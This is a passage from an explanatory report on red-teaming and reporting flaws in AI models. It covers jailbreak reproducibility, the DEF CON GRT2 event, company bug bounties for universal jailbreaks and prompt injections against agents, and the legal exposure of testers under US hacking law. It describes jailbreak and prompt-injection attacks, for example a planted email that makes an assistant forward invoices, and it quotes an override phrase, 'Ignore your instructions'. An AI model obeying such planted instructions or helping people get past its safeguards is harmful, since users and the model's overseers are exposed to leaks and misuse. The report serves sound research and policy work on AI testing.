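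Finally, the report needs to include the sampling settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Every model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and a seed is the number that starts the random draws. An AI grader classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

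Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different classifications on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5% at temperature 0 to 24% at temperature 1, so a vendor that reran a prompt at a different temperature might well get a different result. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of requests changed classification. Larsen attributes these changes to small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to the grader's inconsistency. When two AI graders classified the same answers, they agreed 89% of the time.

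Larsen tested plain harmful requests on small models, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial models or to jailbreaks. Part of the variation came from requests whose harm is debatable. For example, answers to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than answers about self-harm.

### Hosted models and safeguards outside the model

Retesting is even harder when the model runs on the vendor's servers, where users cannot check the version. Cattell and colleagues write that updates may change such a model's behaviour from day to day, and that outsiders can no longer reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. As an example of how hard such claims are to replicate and verify, they cite the New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which alleged that ChatGPT had reproduced the newspaper's articles word for word.

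A finder whose prompt stops working cannot tell whether the vendor has changed the model or the flaw rarely appears. If the vendor has kept the old version and the records of the original session, it can find out. A report should therefore give the date, time, account and any version name the product displays. If the vendor keeps no records, or will not look at them, the finder has only her own log, which the vendor can dispute.

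The access route matters because some safeguards sit outside the model. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy to the model's instructions and filters inputs when outside developers use the model through the programming interface (API). An app might have different instructions and filters, so a prompt that works in the app may fail through the API even with the same underlying model. A company can also change a filter without changing the model or its version number.

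### The DEF CON trial

AI Village, which organises AI events at the DEF CON hacking conference, tried this kind of reporting at Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2) in August 2024. Participants at the previous year's event had looked for single examples of bad behaviour. This time the organisers wanted proper evaluations, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. The target was OLMo combined with WildGuard, a second model meant to stop harmful requests and answers. Staff from the Allen Institute for AI and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor and judged the reports.

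Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Participants had many claims in the model card to disprove. McGregor and colleagues, who include panel members, describe these claims as intentionally lofty and unachievable. Shea-Blymyer recalls that many were stated as rates, such as refusing at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

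The panel judged reports on significance, evidence and consistency. For significance, it asked whether the report showed a violation of the model card that called for a change to the card or the model. For evidence, it asked how the participant had chosen and altered the prompts, and how many there were. McGregor and colleagues describe consistency as whether the behaviour violated the documentation, but AI Village's *Rubric* describes it as whether a published evaluation already covered the case. Under the rubric, a participant who contradicted an existing test had to meet a higher standard of proof than one who examined something new. OLMo's card cited a benchmark that included malware, so the panel would have looked more closely at a claim that OLMo eagerly helped people write malware.

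The panel changed the payments after half a day of judging. Many participants had submitted single prompts that got past the safeguards, as they might for a software vulnerability. The panel raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report that justified changing the model card, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced a violation. It then judged all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

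Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks of this kind and might have earned $50 for each without showing anything systematic, so at the end of the first day the panel made jailbreaks ineligible for the $50 tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only with evidence of a more general failure.

McGregor and colleagues still think the lower tier was worthwhile. They describe a security engineer who began by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. After winning some $50 bounties and talking to the panel several times, he produced evidence of systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small payments, though this is a judgement about one person.

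#### The legal-advice report

Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), submitted the report on legal advice that changed OLMo's model card. He too had started with a jailbreak. After talking to an organiser, he concluded that he should attack the model card instead of the model, and looked for a common use that the card did not mention.

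He first tried to get OLMo to agree with popular misconceptions about the law, but had to read each answer closely to judge whether it was wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada. Any summary of that bill had to be invented, so failures were easy to recognise.

His report contained eight prompts and statistics on how often each had worked. The panel replied that he was close to a high-tier bounty but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more. The report won the prize for best single submission. The panel added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice, and that such advice was no substitute for a qualified professional.

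The report showed that OLMo invented laws readily and across many prompts, which its model card had not warned users about. It gives little idea of how often OLMo would mislead a lawyer in ordinary use, because twenty prompts by one author are not a random sample of legal questions and few lawyers ask about imaginary bills.

#### A misconfigured filter

While processing the reports, the panel found that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard flagged a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo could still comply, which made jailbreaks easier.

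Participants could not see this arrangement. Most of them reported failures of the content filter, so many of their results partly reflected how the organisers had connected the two models. Those results were valid for the system at DEF CON, but someone using WildGuard with fixed refusals might not get them. Users of commercial products often cannot see how the vendor has combined its models and filters either, which makes it harder to work out what they are testing.

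#### Judging 200 reports

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not present a few failures as typical and hide the other results. In spot checks, the panel found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needed its own peer review. The judging panel began with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the reports gave an example of a known type of failure without showing that the failure was systematic. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the judges worked nonstop throughout the weekend and evaluated every report by hand.

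Some decisions needed specialist knowledge, such as legal questions or whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. Others depended on why a user might want the information, or on what different cultures consider offensive. On the second day, the organisers required reports in English because the judges had struggled with samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

McGregor and colleagues recommend better tools, including a way for finders to label each answer as safe or unsafe and a reputation system that filters out people who submit poor reports. They also suggest that vendors consider prohibiting any use for which they lack the expertise to judge reports. This would reduce the workload, but it would also leave outsiders less to report, as a sparse model card does.

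GRT2 covered one open model for two days, with a vendor that wanted reports and had agreed to revise its documentation in public. The panel sat in the same room as the participants and helped them improve their evidence, which would be difficult for a company receiving thousands of reports from strangers. A commercial vendor might also be less willing to accept findings that could embarrass it or drive away customers. The developer and its partner made the decisions, with the organisers available for appeals, so the event did little to test the independent panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. McGregor and colleagues expect future versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but the immediate changes were to the model card.

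### Later contests and standards

AI Village later concluded that the evaluations behind the model card had been a problem too. The GRT2 organisers had assumed that these tests were accurate, but AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* explains that faulty ones could give false assurance about a model's behaviour. Vendors also found the reports from the first two events hard to use in large numbers because of their format. For its third event, announced for DEF CON in August 2025, AI Village offered bounties for finding errors or gaps in the evaluations.

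That same month, OpenAI launched a larger contest on the data science platform Kaggle, which attracted more than 5,900 participants according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the German machine learning centre MCML. The target was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so everyone could run an identical copy and OpenAI could not change it during the contest.

In OpenAI's *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), teams could submit up to five findings and competed for ten prizes of $50,000. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 for reproducibility, among other qualities. A finding that nobody could reproduce scored 0, and a fully scripted run that gave the same result every time scored 5. A 10 required an automatic test that demonstrated the problem across variations. The higher standard is useful because a finder could try 300 seeds and submit the only one that produced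 a bad answer. Anyone could then recreate that answer exactly, without learning how rare it was.

Publishing the full set-up also makes it easier to correct mistakes. One entrant, ndurner, later found that his submission had compared results against the wrong baseline, which reversed the apparent direction of a change in how often the model failed to refuse. He published a correction with the exact prompts, seeds and code so that others can check the new result.

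Gray Swan used automated judging to reduce the judges' workload in another contest, a competition to attack AI agents that it ran with the UK AI Security Institute. The institute helped to calibrate the automated judging and reviewed appeals by hand. Errors in the automated judging can still go unnoticed if nobody appeals.

Standards for this kind of evidence are at an early stage. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". It asked for comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University researchers noted in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They also concern automated benchmark tests, so a finder and a vendor would still have to agree on how many trials a flaw report needs.

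## What AI bug bounties pay for and what they have found

At DEF CON in 2024, the judges could change the bounty amounts halfway through the event when they received too many single jailbreaks, but a company that runs a bounty all year has to set its rules in advance. When AI companies began doing so in 2023, most paid for security defects and excluded their models' outputs, although the first proposals for AI bounties had asked them to pay for reports of harmful behaviour.

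### Bounties for biased algorithms

In a 2018 Motherboard article, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, the legal scholar Amit Elazari called on companies to pay outsiders who found discriminatory or otherwise harmful algorithms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and several dozen co-authors, took up the idea and recommended that AI developers try bounties for bias and safety problems. It left open how to set prices, handle fixes and avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour.

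In 2021 Twitter ran a bounty on the software that cropped large photos to the part people were most likely to look at. Users had complained that the software favoured white faces, and Twitter's own researchers had measured a modest bias. The company had already cut back automatic cropping when it published the code and gave outsiders about a week to show what other harms the software could cause, with a first prize of $3,500. Bogdan Kulynych won by altering computer-generated portraits and recording how the software's scores changed. It tended to give higher scores to faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

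This flaw was unusually easy to study. Everyone could run the same code, which scored each part of an image, so entrants could measure a bias directly. Twitter also had little to lose, because it was already moving away from the feature. Flaws in a chatbot are harder to study, and a company whose main product is a chatbot has more to lose.

*Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), by Josh Kenway and colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, examines how security bounties work and how their design could inform programs aimed at harms such as discrimination. When large AI companies set up bounties in 2023, however, they started from their existing security programs.

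### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI (2023) opened its bounty on 11 April 2023, less than five months after it released ChatGPT, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other organizations, handles the submissions and payments. Pringle (2023) reported 14 flaws on the first day, with an average payout of $1,287.50. According to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, Bugcrowd found the initial response "noisy", with many newcomers who were keen to learn but not yet finding critical defects.

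OpenAI's bug bounty excluded model behaviour from the start. The company said on launch day that such flaws are not discrete bugs with a direct fix (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The programme's rules on Bugcrowd exclude jailbreaks, hallucinations and malicious code that a user persuades the model to write, unless the finder can show a verifiable effect on the security of a service. OpenAI may reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases".

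Within those limits, OpenAI had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities by March 2026, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company had raised the maximum reward to $100,000 a year earlier, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000. The base reward for a typical critical defect in a core product such as ChatGPT is up to $30,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

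### Google and Microsoft

Microsoft and Google extended their bounties to generative AI in October 2023. Microsoft began with the AI features of its Bing search engine and offered rewards of $2,000 to $15,000. Google's published criteria covered hidden prompt injections that changed a victim's account, but not jailbreaks that affected only the user's own session.

Google launched a separate bounty program for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Google said researchers had earned more than $430,000 for AI-related reports since 2023. It continued to exclude harmful content from bounties and asked people to report it from inside the product. It argued that such problems need long-term work on many users' reports, while a bounty is meant to pay individuals quickly for single findings.

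Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to refine prices and the criteria for judging reports. It also publishes a severity table for AI flaws. One category covers altered input that produces a highly unexpected output, but the output must be "deterministic", so a failure that appears in one run out of 50 would not fit the category.

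Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws, and 20 of them used the same price list for AI and ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one.

### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic offered to pay for jailbreaks only if they were universal. It had already run an invite-only program for safety issues in its released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, although Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. The August 2024 expansion was new in asking outsiders to attack a safeguard before it went into use.

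The safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of filters that check the user's messages and the model's answers. Anthropic's staff listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard and recipes for mustard gas. They then used Claude to generate many examples of each and trained the filters on them. Participants had to get detailed answers to a fixed set of forbidden questions, using a single method for all of them.

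| Program | Open to | Target | Top reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| August 2024 | Invited testers | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak from 183 active participants in over 3,000 hours |
| February 2025 | Anyone | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |
| May 2025 | Invited testers | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, counting those from other testing |
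| Ongoing (terms of March 2026) | Accepted applicants | Questions on biological threats | $35,000 | No totals in the program's terms |

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of the filters was unfit for release because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it against 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters. The company then opened a week-long public demo in February 2025.

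The demo attracted 13,960 people, of whom 339 got past at least one question. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight for five days, but four entrants (one a team of two) did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's jailbreak was borderline universal. It paid $55,000 in total, including unplanned prizes for the two entrants who had not won an announced prize.

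Claude graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had worked properly. Anthropic rechecked the two entrants who had stopped at question seven, so grading errors probably did not change who won.

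Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It also says that jailbroken answers usually contained less detail than those of an unguarded model. However, entrants moved to the next question as soon as they had a passing score, which makes this comparison less reassuring. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed scored higher on average than the unguarded model's answers (4.8 against 4.4).

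Anthropic has raised its bounties with each program. The safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000 and justifies the top figure by calculating that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. Only winners earn at that rate, and in the public demo, $55,000 over 3,700 hours averaged about $15 an hour, with nearly all the participants earning nothing.

### OpenAI's biology bounties and Safety Bug Bounty

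In 2025 OpenAI also began paying for jailbreaks, but only by invitation and on one subject. Its biology bounties for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI (2026) confirms that it runs private campaigns of this kind from time to time, but does not report any results, including whether anyone won.

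The same announcement opened the public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, which covers risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Quinn puts the maximum payout at $7,500, compared with the $100,000 then available for security defects. OpenAI pays for prompt injections that hijack its AI agents, agents that perform forbidden actions on its website at scale, and leaks of proprietary information about how its models reason. It also pays for ways around its account restrictions, such as its controls against automated use.

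OpenAI still excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI now pays for more kinds of harm than it did in 2023, but it still wants reports of distinct problems that can be fixed individually.

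The rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time makes reports quick to check, but it excludes flaws that work less often and can still do harm when tried on many users. For example, a planted email that makes an assistant forward an invoice only one time in ten would not qualify for a bounty, but a criminal who sent it to 1,000 users of that assistant could expect about 100 invoices.

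### Public contests and official guidance

Gray Swan, the security company that tested AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute, runs contests on a platform called the Arena. Unlike company bounties, one contest can cover several developers' models. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that entrants in the first competition, in September 2024, jailbroke models from every vendor. Open-source models from Chinese laboratories often failed within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to jailbreak, but usually not much more than a day.

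Gray Swan's latest contest offered $300,000 for prompt injections against AI agents, with Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Fredrikson says models have become substantially more robust since 2024. Setting up an attack on an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson says that number would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them engaged.

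A public contest lets customers and developers roughly compare companies under similar conditions. It is less useful for judging the most dangerous capabilities. Gray Swan tests models without safeguards only in private arenas, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute advise companies that want to pay people for finding ways around their AI safeguards. They see such programs as a promising way to involve outside researchers, but warn that sorting the reports takes considerable staff time and that a developer needs sound basic security before it starts. They advise developers to define the scope clearly, make reports easy to track and reproduce, and finish their own reviews first. Otherwise, a company may pay outsiders for flaws its own staff could have found quickly.

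### How payment rules change what people report

A jailbreak that works with one wording often works with many. If a company pays for each successful prompt, a finder can earn more by sending 100 variants than by explaining what they have in common. Software vendors can reject reports as duplicates if one repair would fix them all. OpenAI's security rules, for example, promise credit only to the first person who reports a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration. With a language model, nobody knows beforehand which jailbreaks a round of retraining will stop, so companies have no equally firm way to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw.

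Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that entrants in Gray Swan's contest with the UK AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts, and that more than 60,000 succeeded. Automated judging lets a contest handle that volume, which would be too much for a company whose staff read every report. Developers can also use the attempts as training data.

Anthropic deals with this by paying for the method. Its payments rise with the number of questions a jailbreak gets the model to answer and with the quality of the answers, so a finder has a reason to combine 100 variants into one general technique. The DEF CON judges similarly reserved their largest payments for evidence of systematic failure.

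#### Universal jailbreaks and narrow ones

Paying only for universal jailbreaks also affects what skilled testers work on. Anthropic's program pays only for findings about biological threats, so a tester who found that a model encourages self-harm in long conversations with teenagers would get nothing. She could still report it to Anthropic's safety staff, but she would have less reason to spend 50 hours confirming it.

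Anthropic defends the narrow scope on the grounds that it expects someone without expertise who wanted to build a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A trick that works for one question would be of little use to such a person, while a universal jailbreak would provide reliable help throughout. Anthropic concedes in the safeguards report that protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough, for instance if someone could get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without the model. It considers this less likely but is uncertain.

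The argument is reasonable for biological weapons but does not carry over easily to other harms. A hacker, for example, may need only a single piece of working attack code. A narrow jailbreak also led to government restrictions in June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both for everyone and restored them on 1 July.

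ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reported that Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that recalling a model over such a jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. Later tests supported part of Anthropic's case, since every model tested, including much smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration code. The flaw did not qualify as universal, but it still took Anthropic's newest models off the market for nearly three weeks. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne program for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

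#### Non-disclosure terms

Participants in Anthropic's continuing program must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets them say that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The written terms of OpenAI's security bounty are less strict. Finders must keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorizes its release, which the company aims to do within 90 days of the report.

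Some of this secrecy is justified, because the question set would tell attackers which details the filters guard, and a working universal jailbreak is dangerous while the model is still vulnerable to it. Those reasons weaken once a fix is in place. The same method may also work on other companies' models, and under a permanent restriction the finder cannot warn them without permission. Someone who reports a software flaw outside any bounty can set a publication date, as Project Zero does, and the vendor has to plan around it. A finder who has signed Anthropic's terms can no longer put that pressure on the company.

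The terms also make it hard to challenge a payment. Anthropic decides how much a jailbreak is worth by its own criteria, and a participant who thinks a payment is unfair cannot publish the finding for others to judge. Anthropic, however, may keep, use and publish all submissions indefinitely.

Anthropic releases some information itself. After the 2025 demo, it named the winners, described the general types of strategy that had worked and acknowledged the grader's errors. After the Fable 5 suspension, it promised to share newly discovered jailbreaks quickly with government partners, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to develop a common way to rate jailbreaks. These steps could spread findings without the finder being involved, but Anthropic still chooses what to share and with whom.

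#### Reports written by AI

Language models have made it much easier to write a convincing bug report but no easier to check one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data transfer program curl, ended its bounty in January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he wrote that fewer than one report in 20 had proved genuine in 2025. If each report takes an hour to check, a maintainer spends more than 20 hours for every real defect. False reports about a chatbot could take longer to dismiss than these reports about ordinary software, because engineers may have to rerun the prompts many times.

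Companies have tried several ways to limit the problem. Two of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied have policies on researchers' use of AI, and one of these policies requires researchers to disclose it. OpenAI now multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports and gives loyalty bonuses, because it says a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the defect. Gray Swan requires a person to direct each AI agent in its contests and bars anyone who lets an agent misbehave unsupervised.

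An invitation-only program avoids most of the flood of submissions. Anthropic says it restricts entry so that it can give participants timely feedback, and in 2024 it looked for experienced AI security researchers or people who had already shown they could find jailbreaks. The drawback is that this kind of selection can miss talented people without a relevant career. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might not have looked like a strong candidate on an application form.

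### What an unclaimed bounty shows about a safeguard

When nobody wins a bounty, the safeguard may be strong. It may also be that too few people tried, that they gave up early, or that someone succeeded and kept the method for private use. Figures from Anthropic's first two programs allow a rough check on how much the failure to find a universal jailbreak in 2024 proved.

If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per H hours of work, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/H). The public demo produced one in about 3,700 hours. If the 2024 prototype had been equally easy to break, the chance of nobody breaking it in 3,000 hours would have been e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%. The unclaimed prize is therefore hardly any evidence that the prototype was harder to break than the later version in the demo.

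The 2024 program found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of testing, which rules out a weak safeguard. If testers needed 100 hours on average to find one, the chance of finding none in that time would be practically zero. If they needed 1,000 hours, it would be 5%. The result supports the claim that universal jailbreaks of the prototype took a great deal of work, probably more than 1,000 hours across a group of experienced testers.

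However, the calculation treats all hours as equivalent, which they are not. The 183 active participants in 2024 spent an average of about 16 hours each, while the four people who passed every question in the demo needed at least 33. Many of the 2024 participants may have stopped long before someone with their skill would have succeeded, and the total of 3,000 hours does not show this.

The result also applies only to the system that people tested. Anthropic warns in its report that the filters it deployed are smaller than the demo's and could not refuse as many harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past. Other questions may be easier to get answers to, and attackers will learn. But the demo was easier to attack than a system in normal use in two ways. Participants had a grader that told them when an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test instructions by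 following them. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and update the filters.

The number of people trying matters more after release. If 100 people each spent 40 hours on a safeguard as strong as the demo's, the chance that at least one would find a universal jailbreak would be about 66%, and that person could share it with everyone. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported no known universal jailbreak but said that someone would probably find one eventually.

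## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

People who attack a model under a company's bounty have its permission as long as they keep to the rules, but people who test a model on their own initiative often don't. They might want to measure whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups, or to publish a jailbreak that no bounty covers. The company can close their accounts or sue them, and in theory a US prosecutor could charge them with hacking.

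### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company agrees to its terms of service, which normally list forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the methods researchers use to find flaws, including jailbreaks. A company could sue a researcher for breaking these terms, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive, while suspending her account takes minutes. Most companies did not promise to explain a suspension.

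Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. One exception is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund. It also blocked his credit cards and email addresses, which made the account hard to replace, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

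Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that the threat of suspension also led them to choose milder topics, such as text instead of images, or to show sensitive findings only to close contacts. These accounts come from informal conversations with people who had decided to do the research anyway. The group acknowledges that this leaves out anyone the risk deterred altogether, so the accounts cannot show how much research never happened.

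### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. Its central provision forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Congress passed the law in 1986, when only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet, and never explained what authorization means, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025). That paper is from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has campaigned to narrow the law.

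Courts disagreed for years about whether breaking a website's terms of service violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, researchers planned to create fake accounts on employment websites, against the sites' terms, to look for discrimination. A federal judge concluded in 2020 that breaking the terms would not by itself be a crime under the CFAA. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had looked up information in a police database for money. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases. The officer had misused the database, but his job gave him access to it, so he had not violated the CFAA.

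#### Does the Act reach a jailbreak?

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models. It uses "prompt injection" for both jailbreaks typed by a user and instructions planted by a third party.

The clearest case of liability is a tester who gets past a login to reach a model she has no right to use. She would be liable even if she only wanted to help the company, because liability depends on whether she meant to gain access, whatever her motive.

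For testers who have an account, as most do, whether they exceed their authorized access depends on how a court divides a language model into "areas". Suppose a tester uses a jailbreak to make a chatbot reveal confidential training data. If exceeding access means entering a separate part of the system, she has not done so, because she typed into the same box as everyone else. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into telling him a secret. But other passages in *Van Buren* refer to obtaining off-limits information, without requiring the person to enter anywhere. On that reading, getting past a filter could be enough. Albert and colleagues think the case for liability is reasonable but far from certain.

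Other lawyers are more confident but disagree with each other. An article in Lawfare argues that prompt injection breaks the law in the same way as an SQL injection attack on a database. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes a user who cannot get a chatbot to write a password-cracking tool until they ask for a sample to use in a cybersecurity class. The paper finds it hard to call this hacking, because the user only asked a question the company did not want answered. The argument against calling it hacking is stronger for open-weight models, because the developer has already given the user the entire model.

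The comparison with SQL injection fits well when a tester extracts another customer's messages, because she has obtained restricted records much as a database attacker would. It fits less well when she gets the chatbot to write an insult, because she has obtained only new text that the model generated for her.

#### Damage and planted instructions

A separate provision of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer by knowingly sending it a program, information, code or command. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, and courts have generally held that leaking information does not count. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text is therefore unlikely to violate this provision. The risk rises if the test affects other people. An appeals court found that a union had caused damage by flooding a company with calls and emails. By the same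 reasoning, Albert and colleagues conclude that a tester could be liable if her prompts interrupted the service or corrupted the answers that other users received.

Planted instructions raise a different difficulty. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* points out that an attacker who hides text on a web page never directly interacts with the victim's assistant. The victim's own request causes the assistant to read the page, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the attacker gained access through an unwitting user. A researcher can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the text in her own inbox and testing her own account, though the assistant's provider could still object.

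Albert and colleagues also consider a free-speech defence. When Boston's transit authority sued in 2008 to stop the MIT students' talk on fare cards, a judge doubted that speaking to an audience counted as transmitting information under the Act. A tester might similarly argue that punishing an English sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" restricts speech, but a court could respond that the sentence works like computer code, which receives less protection. The Boston case ended without a full ruling, so it offers limited guidance.

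In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The allegation was part of OpenAI's defence against the newspaper's copyright suit, but an academic with less legal support might well take it as a warning.

#### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do, and did, "good-faith security research". *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes the policy and warns that prosecutors could still bring other charges, such as wire fraud, if an attack on an AI system causes financial loss.

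The policy defines the protected work as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. This definition covers a researcher who makes an assistant leak a password, but it does not clearly cover one who measures racial bias, since biased answers do not expose data or weaken a system's defences. Longpre and colleagues had to extend the definition to cover safety research, which they define as attempts to produce any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids.

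Even for security research, the policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. The department can withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own computer-crime law.

### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Researchers worried that a court might apply this rule to an AI company's access controls. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and the request later expanded to cover "trustworthiness" research.

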